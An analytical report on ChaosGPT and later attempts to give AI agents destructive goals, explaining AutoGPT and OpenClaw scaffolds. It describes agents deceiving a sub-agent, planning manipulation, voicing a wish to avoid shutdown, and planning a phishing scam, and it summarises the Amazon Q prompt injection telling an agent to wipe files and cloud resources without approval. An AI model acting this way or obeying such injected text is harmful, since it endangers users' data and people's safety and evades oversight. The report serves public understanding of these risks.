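# ChaosGPT and later public attempts to unleash destructive AI agents

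## How AI agents work and which episodes are covered

ChaosGPT was an AI agent that an anonymous person set up in April 2023 and told to destroy humanity. The person put a video of the attempt on YouTube. The agent looked up weapons on the web, posted threats on Twitter and went silent within weeks. Other people have since given agents hostile goals, for reasons ranging from curiosity to sabotage, and the software they used has become much more capable. What these agents could do depended on both the AI model and the software around it, so this section starts with that software.

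A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is an example. On its own, such a model can write an email but cannot send it. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act towards a goal without a person approving each step. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies the loop, memory and tools.

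Toran Bruce Richards, who runs a small company in Edinburgh, released the scaffold AutoGPT (then spelled Auto-GPT) on 30 March 2023, and ChaosGPT ran on it. At about the same time Yohei Nakajima, a venture investor in Seattle, wrote a simpler scaffold, BabyAGI. Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, reports that Nakajima had wanted to automate a whole start-up and that a friend came up with the name. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which BabyAGI was not. Nakajima's original version did not act on its own answers, but other developers soon wrote versions that acted on the internet.

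These scaffolds are simpler than their reputation suggests. Dan Chen of the investment firm Sequoia spent an afternoon reading the code of several and, in *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, describes AutoGPT as little more than light prompting in a loop, with a memory and the ability to run code it has written.

### One turn of the AutoGPT loop

The user starts by typing a name, a role and up to five goals for the agent. In the Tom's Hardware article *How To Create Your Own Auto-GPT AI Agent*, Les Pounder named his agent PiProjectsBot and gave it the role of inventing projects for the Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. Its goals included saving the ideas to a file and shutting down when done. A user who types nothing gets a default agent, Entrepreneur-GPT, whose goals are to increase its net worth, grow a Twitter account and run several businesses.

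The scaffold wraps these few lines in a much longer text and sends it all to the model. One user published an example from 18 April 2023 as *AutoGPT's Prompt* (2023). The name, role and goals are near the top, and most of the rest is fixed. The fixed text includes a note that short-term memory holds only about 4,000 words, so the model should save anything important to files. It also lists nineteen commands, including searching Google, opening a web page, reading, writing and deleting files, running Python code, running shell commands (direct instructions to the computer's operating system) and declaring the task complete. Another version of the list had a command for sending a tweet.

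The fixed text also includes an instruction to decide everything without the user's help and to pursue simple strategies "with no legal complications". That line stays the same whatever goals the user types, so a goal of ending humanity would appear a few lines below it in the same prompt.

The model has to reply in a two-part format that the scaffold can read automatically. The part labelled "thoughts" has slots for a statement of the situation, the reasoning, a short plan, a criticism of the model's own behaviour and a summary for the user. The other part names one command and its arguments. Richards chose the labels, and it is easy to read too much into them. A model that must fill a slot for reasoning will write something that reads like reasoning, but the text need not be a faithful account of what led to the command. When a screenshot shows an agent "thinking" about something sinister,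 the command and its result are much better evidence of what the agent did.

KnowTechie's *How to use Auto-GPT* shows a harmless run turn by turn. The user had set up Playlist-GPT to make a playlist that suited a mood. In one turn:

1. The model wrote that its next step should be to start a helper, gave its reasons and plan, and criticised itself in advance by noting that it had to describe the mood accurately.
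2. It chose the command for starting a second agent, with the name "song_finder" and an opening question about the user's current mood.
3. AutoGPT stopped and waited. The user could approve the command, approve a whole series, quit, or type a comment. This user typed "happy".
4. The scaffold passed that word back to the model as human feedback, and the next turn began.

In the following turns, the model messaged song_finder, which asked about genre. The model answered on the user's behalf that it preferred pop, and song_finder returned ten songs. The model then chose the command for adding text to a file. The scaffold wrote the songs to playlist.txt and returned a line reporting success, and the model then asked whether the user wanted any songs removed.

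The model only produced text that named a command, and ordinary program code carried it out on the file. An agent can therefore act only through the commands its scaffold offers, though a command that runs code or shell instructions allows a very wide range of actions.

The model retains nothing between calls, so AutoGPT stores a record of what has happened and includes some of it in later prompts. By default it saved this record in a file on the user's machine, but users could instead connect a vector database, which finds stored passages similar in meaning to the current one. In the April prompt, recalled material goes under the line "This reminds you of these events from your past". That section is empty in the published example, as one would expect at the start of a run. The prompt then ends with a request for the next command.

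Each turn requires at least one call to OpenAI, and the user pays for every call. Kahn quotes the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who in April 2023 considered accidental bills the most immediate risk of such agents but could also easily imagine agents that people would struggle to control.

### Continuous mode and sub-agents

In the normal setting, the scaffold carries out a command only after the user approves it. In continuous mode, it carries out each command as soon as the model chooses it, and the loop runs until the model marks the task complete, the user presses Ctrl+C or something breaks. In Auto-GPT's April 2023 instructions, the developers put a skull beside the heading for this mode, advised against using it, and warned that it was "potentially dangerous and may cause your AI to run forever". They added that the agent might do things the user would not usually authorise, and a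 disclaimer made users solely responsible for the results.

Continuous mode gives the agent the same commands but runs them without asking the user to approve each one, so a bad step can happen before anyone notices it. A user who approves every step without reading it gets much the same result.

The developers later added some limits. AutoGPT's user guide describes an option that caps the number of turns in continuous mode, and a default that stops the agent from reading or writing files outside one folder. Users can switch that default off, but the guide advises doing so only where the agent could do no damage.

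A sub-agent is a second model instance that an agent starts and gives a task, as Playlist-GPT did with song_finder. AutoGPT's prompt described its sub-agents as suited to simple tasks and running on GPT-3.5, an older and cheaper model than GPT-4. In the playlist run, the sub-agent only answered messages, and talk of an AI "recruiting other AIs" can mean no more than that. In principle, though, a scaffold can give sub-agents their own tools, and then a single instruction from one person can set many of them to work.

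### Hosted models and open-weight models

AutoGPT ran on the user's computer and sent each prompt to OpenAI, which ran GPT-4 on its own machines and sent back the reply. The user needed an OpenAI account and a key, a string of characters that identifies the account and lets the company charge for use. OpenAI can therefore inspect the requests, block some of them, or cancel the key, which stops the agent at its next turn.

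The model itself may also refuse harmful requests. Developers teach it to do so through refusal training, usually by showing it such requests with suitable refusals or by rewarding it when it declines. This training works on the text the model receives, so it can fail when that text disguises the request's purpose or splits a harmful job into harmless-looking pieces.

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, because its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public. No company can cut off access to a copy on someone's own computer. A downloaded copy keeps the effects of refusal training, which are in the parameters, but its new owner can train it further to weaken or remove them. The operator is the person who sets up the agent, gives it its goal and pays for it. Once the refusals are removed, the operator is limited only by the cost of the hardware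 and the model's ability.

In 2023 the investor Nathan Benaich told Kahn that most such agents relied on costly calls to OpenAI's models, but that free models as capable as GPT-4 might one day replace them. By April 2026 the documentation for OpenClaw, a newer scaffold, suggested using a small open-weight model for routine checks to save money. An operator could make the same switch after a company closed their account.

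### How OpenClaw differs from AutoGPT

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released OpenClaw in November 2025. It became popular in January 2026 under its earlier names, Clawdbot and Moltbot. Like AutoGPT, it is a scaffold with no model of its own. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* explains that the user chooses an existing model, such as Anthropic's Claude, and the software lets it run commands and handle files. The magazine's reporter forwarded voice memos to his agent, which found transcription software, installed it and transcribed them. Later he told the agent to set up whatever it needed to phone him, and it called him.

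The bigger difference is persistence. An AutoGPT user typed in goals for a job and watched it run, while an OpenClaw agent can stay on for days, with its own accounts and files, and its operator talks to it through apps such as WhatsApp or Telegram. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents*, by Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University, one text file holds the agent's personality and values, another its long-term memory, and a third its rules of conduct, while daily notes record what happened. The agent can edit all of them. A role that an operator writes into the personality file therefore shapes every later session, and the agent may revise it.

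The scaffold also runs the agent when nobody has written to it. In April 2026 it did so every 30 minutes by default, or hourly with some kinds of account, through a feature called "heartbeat". If nothing needed attention, the model sent a set reply, which the scaffold discarded. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* shows that ordinary scheduled jobs have since replaced the feature, with a default check still every half hour. The Bau Lab's agents installed their own email system, and according to the introduction on the lab's page, one of them wrote to everyone in the lab before anyone told it to stop.

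OpenClaw agents can also post and comment on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Binns (2026), in *OpenClaw and Moltbook*, thinks that much of what looks like machine culture there follows patterns in the forums and blogs on which language models were trained. An alarming post by an agent may therefore imitate alarming posts by people, or a person may have asked the agent to write it.

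### Intent, capability and the choice of episodes

Intent here means what the operator wants the agent to bring about, as distinct from the goal text, which is what the operator types into the program. A reader of the Tom's Hardware guide commented that he had entered "Take over the world" as his only goal. He wrote that AutoGPT had asked for a robot body and the nuclear launch codes, and he wondered how he might get them. The goal text was hostile, but he was plainly joking. Conversely, an operator planning a fraud might type only a request to collect email addresses and write a polite message to each. Goal text is therefore weak evidence of intent, though for an anonymous operator it is often most of the evidence there is.

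An agent's capability is what it can do with its model, tools, money and access together. GPT-4 can delete a file when it runs in AutoGPT but not in a chat window. Asking an agent for something does not make it able to provide it. None of AutoGPT's commands could supply a robot body, for instance. Agents can also do unwanted things that nobody intended. In February 2026, news outlets reported that a student's OpenClaw agent had made him a dating profile and begun screening matches without his explicit direction.

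This report covers an episode in full if a person deliberately gave an agent a destructive goal or role, the agent's scaffold let it do more than produce text, and the episode became public. Cases that do not meet all three conditions appear only as comparisons. The dating profile does not qualify because nobody gave the agent a destructive goal. An experiment with Nakajima's original BabyAGI would not qualify because that version could only write down what it proposed.

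This report covers only public attempts, which probably include too many stunts, because someone who wants to do real damage has good reason to keep quiet rather than post a video for attention. The known cases are therefore a poor basis for estimating how often people try to unleash destructive agents.

The episodes and their closest comparisons, in order of date:

- April 2023: ChaosGPT, on AutoGPT
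- Spring 2023: a staged test of BabyAGI
- July 2025: Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant
- Early 2026: a journalist's OpenClaw agent
- Early 2026 onwards: hostile OpenClaw agents on public platforms

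## ChaosGPT in April 2023: its instructions, actions and end

On 5 April 2023, six days after Richards released AutoGPT, an anonymous operator made ChaosGPT public by uploading a video of the agent at work to a YouTube channel called ChaosGPT. The video was titled "ChaosGPT: Empowering GPT with Internet and Memory to Destroy Humanity". A Twitter account, @chaos_gpt, began posting the same day. *ChaosGPT*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Know Your Meme, reports that the video's description called the agent a modified version of AutoGPT that used OpenAI's official API, the paid service that lets outside programs send prompts to OpenAI's models. It is unclear what the operator had modified.

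### The role and the five goals

The operator filled in all five of the goals that AutoGPT allows. The role, as The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* gives it, was a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI". IFLScience printed the goals, each of which came with an explanation:

1. Destroy humanity, because the AI views humans as a threat to its own survival.
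2. Establish global dominance, by gathering as much power and as many resources as it can.
3. Cause chaos and destruction, because the AI enjoys them, whether as amusement or as experiment.
4. Control humanity through manipulation, by using social media and other channels to brainwash followers.
5. Attain immortality, through continued existence, replication and evolution.

A thread on OpenAI's community forum, *ChaosGPT*, has a slightly longer version of the first goal, in which humanity also threatens the planet's well-being.

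The text describes a villain in the third person and gives it motives (fear, pleasure) as well as aims. This gives the model a character to play, and much of what the agent later wrote fits that character. One forum member thought the agent was making all the classic villain mistakes, perhaps because its model had learned from so much writing about film and cartoon villains. That may be right, but the operator had also asked the model to play a villain.

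The five goals work poorly as instructions. Two of them conflict, because an agent that destroyed humanity could not then manipulate it. None describes a result that the agent could reach and check, so a run in continuous mode had no natural end.

### The first video: a search, two tweets and a refusal

The video opens with the program's settings, which show that the operator had switched on continuous mode. According to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023), the agent's first "thoughts" proposed finding the most destructive weapons available to humans and planning how to use them. The agent then searched Google for "most destructive weapons", picked out the Tsar Bomba from a news article and saved what it had found. The Tsar Bomba, which the Soviet Union tested in 1961, is the most powerful nuclear bomb ever detonated.

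No report describes any work on weapons beyond searches of this kind. The agent had looked up a well-known fact that doesn't help anyone build or obtain a bomb. Press coverage suggested more than this. Vice thought it notable that the agent believed nuclear war was the easiest way to make humanity extinct, and a week later wrote that the agent had backed away from trying to incite one, though neither article describes any such attempt. Harrison Dupré joked in *AI Tasked With Destroying Humanity Now Trying New Tactic*, on the news site Futurism, that the agent couldn't find any nukes, but it had only searched for information about them.

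The agent then turned to Twitter. According to Vice, its text proposed a tweet about the Tsar Bomba to attract followers interested in destructive weapons. It posted the tweet at 9:21 a.m., asking "what would happen if I got my hands on one?" Fifteen minutes later it posted another, which called human beings "among the most destructive and selfish creatures in existence" and said it was committed to eliminating them before they did the planet more harm. According to The Decoder, the reasoning the agent displayed for the second tweet was that it would need more power before it could have such a weapon, that manipulating people looked like the best way to get that power, and that an emotional claim about saving the planet would make people easier to win over to its "violent plans".

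ChaosGPT's fourth goal already named social media as the means of control, and the longer version of its first goal gave harm to the planet as a reason for wanting humanity gone. The agent contributed the wording, the hashtags and perhaps the choice of Twitter over other sites. IFLScience, however, presents Twitter as something the agent turned to after other plans had failed, and quotes the agent's reasoning that the site had over 300 million active users.

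The agent proposed to manipulate people only within the law, which The Decoder found funny. The operator's text does not explain this limit. It probably came from AutoGPT's fixed instruction to avoid legal complications, which the model tried to satisfy along with the operator's goals.

In the same video, the agent started a sub-agent, which ran on GPT-3.5, and asked it to research deadly weapons. The sub-agent replied that it was focused only on peace. The agent then wrote a plan to deceive the sub-agent and instruct it to ignore its programming. This did not work, and the agent went back to searching Google itself. Vice places the exchange after the agent decided to tweet, but IFLScience says the agent joined Twitter only after the sub-agent refused. The refusal may have come between the two tweets, but the reports don't make this clear.

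In this exchange, the agent only sent text to another model and sent more when the answer was unhelpful, though several reports described it as an attempt to recruit other AIs. In a copy of AutoGPT's early prompt on the code-sharing site Val Town, the commands for starting and messaging a sub-agent do not give it any tools, so a willing sub-agent could apparently have replied only with what its model had learned in training. A web search was more useful, and the refusal hardly hindered the agent.

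Harrison Dupré wrote that the peaceful agent had shut ChaosGPT down, but the main agent kept running. This sub-agent's refusal is the only point in these reports where a model declined to go along. The main model received the villain's role and goals on every turn. The sub-agent probably received only its name, the task and whatever the main model had written to it. If so, the request for help with deadly weapons reached it without the villain story.

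### The second video: manipulation in the open

The operator's second video, "ChaosGPT: Hidden Message", appeared within about a week. Harrison Dupré gives the longest quotation from its text, in which the agent compared how feasible its goals were. According to the agent, destroying humanity might require power and resources "which I currently do not have". Global dominance was inefficient because it needed a lot of resources and might fail because of unforeseen challenges. Chaos and destruction might be easy to achieve but would not bring the agent closer to its final objective. The agent described control through manipulation as achievable with its present resources. The passage she quotes does not mention immortality.

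The agent's admission about power and resources was accurate, but it had no basis for saying that chaos and destruction might be easy, since it had so far managed only some searches and a couple of tweets. The change of plan may also reflect the agent's own judgement less than it seems to. AutoGPT gives every agent, whatever its goals, the same fixed instructions to reflect on past decisions, criticise its own behaviour and finish in as few steps as possible, because every command costs money. A model that reads these instructions alongside five impossible goals will naturally write that it should begin with the least difficult one.

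The new plan had four steps:

1. Analyse the comments on the earlier tweets.
2. Respond with a new tweet that promotes the cause and encourages supporters.
3. Research techniques for manipulating people.
4. Use "social media and other communication channels" to work on people's emotions and win them over.

The six quoted words in the last step also appear in the operator's fourth goal, so the plan the agent had reached after two videos was one its operator had typed in at the start.

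In the "criticism" slot of its replies, the agent warned that emotional manipulation might backfire, that its methods should stay legal, and that it should avoid exposing itself to authorities who might shut it down. The last warning looks like an AI trying to protect itself only when read out of context. A model with the goal of immortality had to name a weakness in its own plan, and detection is an obvious one. The agent did not act on the warning. It posted under its own name on a public account, and the operator put its private reasoning on YouTube.

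Vice's *AI Tasked With ‘Destroying Humanity’ Now ‘Working on Control Over Humanity’* noted the same problem with secrecy. The agent wrote that Twitter was a good place to manipulate people "while attempting to conceal my true intentions". Its tweets then deceived nobody, since they said that the masses are easily swayed and that people without conviction are the most vulnerable to manipulation, with hashtags for chaos, domination and control.

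On 9 April the account carried out the second step of the plan. It combined its answers to several users into single tweets, which fits the stated intention to respond with a new tweet. It assured a worried user that its programming was flawless and that destroying humanity was for the greater good. It praised another for recognising its superiority and promised them a reward under its rule. It told a third user to embrace the cause and spread the message, and told a fourth that humanity was doomed. These tweets look more like answers to whoever had commented than the attempt to recruit internet personalities that Know Your Meme describes. For the third step, the agent announced that it would research manipulation techniques after the tweets, but none of the reports describes what it found, or whether it looked.

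### How many people it reached

Vice's first article reported that ChaosGPT's Twitter account had 19 followers and two tweets. Its follow-up the next week reported about 2,600 followers and fewer than a hundred likes per tweet. IFLScience later put the number of followers at over 7,000, and Harrison Dupré put it at about 10,000. The video drew more than 119,000 views in its first week.

Vice's figure for likes needs correcting. Screenshots that Know Your Meme collected show 162 likes and 34,000 views for the Tsar Bomba tweet, and 422 likes and 111,800 views for the one about selfish creatures. Vice's figure better fits the replies of 9 April, one of which had 59 likes and 26,500 views. The most popular tweet got about one like for every 265 views, and the later reply about one for every 450. The agent's deliberate attempt to win supporters therefore drew fewer likes per view than its opening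 threats.

The account had 19 followers when Vice found it and gained thousands after Vice and others wrote about it, so the growth should not be credited to the agent's persuasion. Harrison Dupré guessed that most followers were there to watch, and found far more derision than praise in the comments. None of the reports describes anyone acting on the agent's behalf. People came to see something strange and rather funny. The agent had helped to make it strange, but an operator could have drawn the same crowd by writing the tweets by hand and saying that an AI had done it.

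### How it ended

"Hidden Message" was ChaosGPT's last video. Twitter suspended the account on 20 April, fifteen days after its first tweet. It is unclear which of Twitter's rules the account had broken. A member of the OpenAI forum was surprised at the ban, saying that the whole thing was obviously a joke and that the bot had published even its secret reasoning. The operator has never come forward or been identified.

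The suspension closed the agent's only channel to the public, but it could not have stopped the agent, since Twitter had no control over the operator's computer or OpenAI. The operator may have kept running it in private or may have stopped days earlier. None of these reports mentions OpenAI cancelling the operator's key.

ChaosGPT could run only while its computer was switched on and its account had money in it, but much of the coverage assumed that it was running all the time. IFLScience told its readers that an AI was attempting to destroy humanity at that moment. Harrison Dupré reasoned that the agent was still going because continuous mode keeps it going until it reaches its goal, but continuous mode only removes the approval step. A member of the OpenAI forum asked at the time who could say that ChaosGPT was even running, since it was an ordinary copy of AutoGPT that would stop whenever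 somebody turned the laptop off.

The two videos and small number of tweets that were published could have come from a handful of sessions, perhaps of an hour or two each. Running the program continuously for a fortnight would have been expensive. Auto-GPT's instructions from that week warn users that it is "quite expensive to run" and advise them to set limits on their spending. This does not prove that the operator ran ChaosGPT only briefly, but it does mean that "ChaosGPT is still trying" was a guess.

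### One witness and many articles

Nearly everything known about the agent's behaviour comes from the operator's two videos. Harrison Dupré credits Vice for the story, Know Your Meme quotes Vice's first article at length, and the other articles describe the same recording. The five or six reports of the sub-agent's refusal are therefore one piece of evidence, a screen recording that the anonymous operator chose to make and publish.

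That person could easily have shaped what viewers saw by running the agent twenty times and publishing the most entertaining run, cutting the stretches in which it got stuck, or changing the fixed text of the prompt. There is no sign that they faked anything. The video shows what AutoGPT and a 2023 model would be expected to produce with that role and those goals, including the stray concern for legality, which a forger would probably not have thought to add. The broad sequence of search, tweet, sub-agent and return to searching is therefore believable, but there is no way to find out how typical it was of the agent's runs.

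The tweets are better evidence, because Twitter recorded the times and the counts and strangers saw the tweets as they appeared. They show what the account posted and when, but not who or what posted it.

Some of the coverage was also wrong about the software. Outlook Business called the scaffold "OpenAI's Auto-GPT", but OpenAI supplied the model and had no part in developing the scaffold. The scaffold's developers were at that time asking readers for donations to cover their OpenAI bills. IFLScience wrongly called AutoGPT a large language model.

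These mistakes probably contributed to a disagreement over which model ChaosGPT used. The Decoder reported GPT-3.5. IFLScience and Outlook Business pointed to GPT-4, and a member of the OpenAI forum thought it was mostly GPT-4, with GPT-3.5 for the sub-agents. AutoGPT's instructions allowed either. GPT-4 was the default, and a separate setting used only GPT-3.5, for people who did not yet have access to GPT-4. The answer therefore depends on whether the operator had that access. The sub-agent's use of GPT-3.5 does not settle the question, since AutoGPT normally used that model for sub-agents.

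The articles that favour GPT-4 seem to rely on AutoGPT's description of itself. The Decoder makes a specific claim about this agent, which is some evidence, but it is one outlet and does not explain how it knew. The model is best treated as unknown. This matters because GPT-4 was much more capable than GPT-3.5, so a failure by the weaker model would show less about the AI of the time.

### What the operator probably had to do

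The searches, saved notes and messages to the sub-agent all match commands in Auto-GPT's early prompt. Once the operator had typed in the goals and supplied an OpenAI key, the agent could have done these things without further help. But the early command list on Val Town has no command for tweeting, and Auto-GPT's instructions from 9 April, four days after the first tweets, cover setting up keys for searching, memory and speech but not for Twitter.

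AutoGPT's developers did add such a command at some point. A copy of its code survives as *AutoGPT / autogpt /commands /twitter.py* on Hugging Face, a site where programmers share models and software. The short script reads four credentials from the user's settings, logs in to Twitter with them and posts the text that the model has written. According to Significant Gravitas' *Releases*, the project's notes on each version, the developers removed the command in version 0.4.0 and left Twitter to optional plug-ins.

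The tweets could have gone out in three ways. The operator may have added a tweeting command, which would explain the word "modified" in the video's description. The agent may have written and run a Python program to post them, since AutoGPT let it run Python files. Or the agent may have only proposed the tweets, and the operator copied them into Twitter by hand. The first seems most likely to me, but only because it needs the fewest assumptions, and the third would have looked much the same to anyone reading the account.

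In all three cases, somebody had to obtain the credentials or be logged in to the account. The news video *Can GPT 4 Prompt Itself?*, from the same month, credited the agent with creating the Twitter account, and IFLScience wrote of the bot "joining Twitter". But the operator almost certainly created the account, because AutoGPT had no command to fill in a sign-up form and the video's description already linked to the account.

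The replies of 9 April raise a similar doubt, because the agent had to read the comments before it could answer them. It might have used its command for opening web pages, or the operator might have pasted the comments in.

| Action | Probable part played by the operator |
|---|---|
| Searching for weapons and saving notes | Typed in the goals, supplied the OpenAI key, switched on continuous mode |
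| Starting and messaging the sub-agent | Nothing further |
| Opening the Twitter account | All of it |
| Posting tweets | Added a tweeting tool with credentials, or posted the text by hand |
| Answering comments | As for tweets, and perhaps supplied the comments |
| Publishing the videos | All of it, including the choice of what to show |

The operator contributed most to the actions that reached the outside world. With only the commands included in AutoGPT that week, ChaosGPT could have searched the web, written files and code on one computer, and exchanged messages with a sub-agent that refused to help it.

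## Other staged tests: BabyAGI, Amazon Q and a journalist's OpenClaw agent

Unlike ChaosGPT's operator, the people behind three other tests explained their actions. A venture investor asked BabyAGI for paperclips, a hacker secretly added a data-wiping instruction to Amazon Q, and a journalist replaced the model behind his personal assistant, an OpenClaw agent. Only the hacker told an agent to destroy anything. The investor and the journalist made harmless requests and got odd answers, so their tests serve here as comparisons.

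### BabyAGI and the paperclips

Yohei Nakajima gave himself a weekend in March 2023 to build the first version of BabyAGI. On a podcast some months later, Cognitive Revolution's *AI Agents, VC Insights on AI, and Building in Public*, he explained that he had modelled it on his own working day: he starts at the top of a task list, adds tasks as they come up and now and then reorders them. The user of BabyAGI types one objective, the model writes a list of tasks, and three prompts then run in a loop:

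1. One tells the model to do the task at the top of the list.
2. Another shows the model the result and asks whether to add any tasks.
3. The last asks the model to put the list in a new order.

The program was 105 lines long. It stored the names of earlier tasks in a vector database, which helped stop it from proposing them again. It had no tools for acting on its answers, so it "did" a task by writing text about it.

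Nakajima first asked for a mobile health company, and the program wrote about business models, fundraising, hiring and competitors. His video drew about a million views, and people asked whether the program could do anything else. He asked it to make the world a better place, and then asked for as many paperclips as possible.

The paperclip request comes from a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in 2003, in which an extremely intelligent machine's only goal is to own as many paperclips as it can. The machine destroys humanity without ill will by using up the resources people need to live. The thought experiment illustrates that great intelligence need not come with human values.

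In Nakajima's retelling, the program's first output was that the objective was "actually kind of dangerous" and that it should begin by creating safety protocols. Somebody alerted Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, and he remarked that this was better than most big AI companies managed. After Yudkowsky shared the post, Nakajima received private messages both from people who fear AI and from people who want it built faster.

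This result is weak evidence that the model was cautious. People had been discussing the paperclip machine online for two decades, nearly always as a warning about AI, and the model's training text must have included plenty of that discussion. A model asked to maximise paperclips is therefore likely to bring up safety. Asking for as many staples as possible would have been a better test, because staples aren't associated with warnings about AI.

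The safety task did not restrain the program either. It was one item on a list, and the reordering prompt could have moved it down on the next pass. Nakajima does not say what the protocols contained or whether the program went on to plan the paperclips. A paperclip run on one of the later versions that could act on the internet would have tested more, because there would have been actions for the protocols to restrict.

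Nakajima wanted to see whether a program written for start-ups could take on other objectives, not to test safety. It could, in that it would write a task list for any of them. His memory of the details is also a little unreliable. He told the podcast that he thought the project came before GPT-4, but OpenAI released GPT-4 in the middle of that month, and Kahn wrote on 15 April that BabyAGI ran on it.

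### The wiping prompt in Amazon Q

Amazon Q is an AI coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. It is available as an extension for Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor, and had been installed more than 964,000 times by July 2025, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025). That month an outsider put a destructive prompt into the extension, and Amazon included the prompt in an official release.

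Tom's Hardware's *Hacker injects malicious, potentially disk-wiping prompt into Amazon's AI coding assistant* printed the prompt. In it, the hacker told the model that it was an AI agent with access to files and a command line, and that its goal was to "clean a system to a near-factory state" and delete the user's cloud resources. The agent was to start with the user's home folder, run until it had finished and log what it deleted. It was also to find the user's AWS accounts and remove their servers, stored files and user accounts.

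Unlike ChaosGPT's five goals, the wiping prompt specified where to start, which commands to use and what to consult when stuck. A coding assistant could do all of this, since it can run commands on a programmer's computer and may find the credentials for a company's servers there. According to Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection*, the inserted code was meant to make Q run without asking for approval, much as continuous mode does in AutoGPT.

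The people at risk were Q's own operators, because a stranger had set the goal of the agent they had installed to help them write code.

#### Dates

Zenity Labs belongs to a company that sells security for AI agents. Its co-founder Michael Bargury reconstructed the sequence from public logs of activity on GitHub, where Amazon keeps the extension's code. The times are in UTC.

- 13 July, morning: an account posts an abusive complaint about Q, which it calls deceptive.
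- 13 July, evening: the same account adds the prompt to the extension's code.
- 17 July: Amazon releases version 1.84.0, with the attacker's code in it.
- 18 July: Amazon takes the malicious code out, and early the next morning it releases version 1.85.0.
- 21 July: the account posts a cryptic complaint about coding agents, in Turkish.
- 23 July: 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* breaks the story, and AWS publishes its first notice about eleven hours later.

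The tampered version was therefore the latest one for about 31 hours.

The hacker and Amazon explain the breach differently. The hacker told 404 Media that they had proposed a code change from an account with no special standing and had then received "admin credentials on a silver platter". AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the breach to an access credential with overly broad permissions. The intruder used it to alter the public code, and Amazon's automatic release process picked up the change. Bargury looked for the proposed change, which the hacker had dated to late June, and found no activity by that account in the extension's code that month. The hacker may have used a different account, so their story is unconfirmed but not disproved.

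#### Why nothing was wiped

The hacker told 404 Media that the wiper was "designed to be defective". AWS attributes the failure to a syntax error, and CyberInsider quotes the company's phrase "incorrectly formatted". Both accounts can be true if the hacker made the error on purpose, which remains in dispute.

The Stack, a technology news site, thought it likely that the intruder had made the attack fail deliberately. Bargury's comments to the site lend this some support. He considered the intruder sophisticated because they had waited for a Sunday, disguised the change as routine work and studied how Amazon assembled its releases. With the same access they could have hidden a back door on the computers of everyone who used these tools, and he was puzzled that they had used it "to create a scene". That looks more like a demonstration than a serious attempt at damage. But a skilled intruder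 can still make a mistake, particularly in code they can't test in Amazon's real release, and someone whose attack had failed by accident would have good reason to call the failure deliberate.

It is also unclear how far the code got. AWS says the error stopped it from executing. The Stack reports that observers could see the faulty prompt executing on customers' machines, though it didn't wipe anything. The extension may have tried to start Q with the prompt and failed before the model did anything, which would roughly fit both accounts.

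Corey Quinn, who writes the newsletter Last Week in AWS, argued that Amazon could not know that nobody had lost data, because the prompt told the agent to keep its log on the same computer it was wiping. His objection matters only if the code could run somewhere, since otherwise Amazon had no need to inspect anyone's computer. Anybody with a copy of version 1.84.0 could check whether the code could run at all. The Stack's report is the main reason not to dismiss Quinn's objection. No source names a customer who lost files.

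Amazon Q's model may never have received a working version of the instruction, so the incident gives no evidence of whether the model would have obeyed it.

#### The stated motive and Amazon's response

The hacker told 404 Media that they wanted to expose Amazon's "AI" "security theater", meaning precautions that are mostly for show, and to see whether the company would publicly admit its poor security. The abusive complaint posted hours before the prompt suggests that the hacker was also angry with the product.

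Amazon quickly revoked and replaced the credential, removed the code, changed its rules for outside contributions and withdrew the bad version. AWS credited a report from security researchers, and the code was gone five days before the article appeared, so Quinn was probably wrong to write that Amazon acted only because a reporter had asked questions.

AWS was slower to disclose the incident and did not tell customers publicly until the evening of 23 July, Pacific time. The Information's *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool* concluded that if the hacker had been testing the company's openness, the company had failed. A former AWS manager told the site that the silence was arguably a bigger mistake than the malicious code.

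Amazon's wording also changed. SC Media quotes the first notice as saying that somebody had "attempted" a "potentially unapproved code modification". In the version of 25 July, Amazon said that the malicious code went out with the extension and told customers to stop using 1.84.0. A spokesperson had meanwhile described updating as "an added precaution". In December the company again called the episode an attempt, in a statement to Fortune (2025) which repeated that it had affected no customer resources. "Attempt" is a fair word for the wiping, but the intruder did alter the product.

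### The WIRED journalist's assistant

Will Knight, who writes about AI for WIRED, tried OpenClaw in early February 2026. Green's *The OpenClaw Warning* describes an ordinary set-up. Knight installed the scaffold on a Linux computer, connected it to Anthropic's model Claude Opus and talked to it through Telegram. The agent could search the web, control his Chrome browser and handle his email. He named it Molty and chose the personality "chaos gremlin".

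Running on Claude, Molty was useful but sometimes exasperating. It picked out important emails and summarised newsletters, though connecting it to Gmail led to several account suspensions. When Knight sent it to buy groceries, it kept trying to order a single portion of guacamole after he had told it to stop, and it repeatedly asked what task it was doing. He eventually took back control of the browser. He also asked it to get him a better deal from his phone company, AT&T, and it produced a sensible five-point plan that included stressing his loyalty as a customer and being ready to leave.

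Knight then switched Molty to a different model, which he ran on his own hardware, and gave it the same task. Green identifies the model as a modified version of gpt-oss 120b, OpenAI's largest open-weight model, with the safety guardrails removed. This time the agent drew up a plan, in Knight's words, "to scam me into handing over my phone" by sending phishing emails. He closed the chat and went back to the earlier model.

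The accounts differ on whether the agent sent anything. Spiers, in *Revenge of the Angry Bot*, writes that the bot "tried to persuade him" to give up his phone, which suggests that messages reached Knight. Green writes that Knight watched the agent compose a series of messages and quickly closed the chat. Green quotes Knight describing a plan, and does not report that the agent sent any messages. The safest reading is that the agent planned the scam and probably drafted some emails before Knight stopped it. Since the agent had access to email and OpenClaw can run unattended, it might have sent them if he had not been watching.

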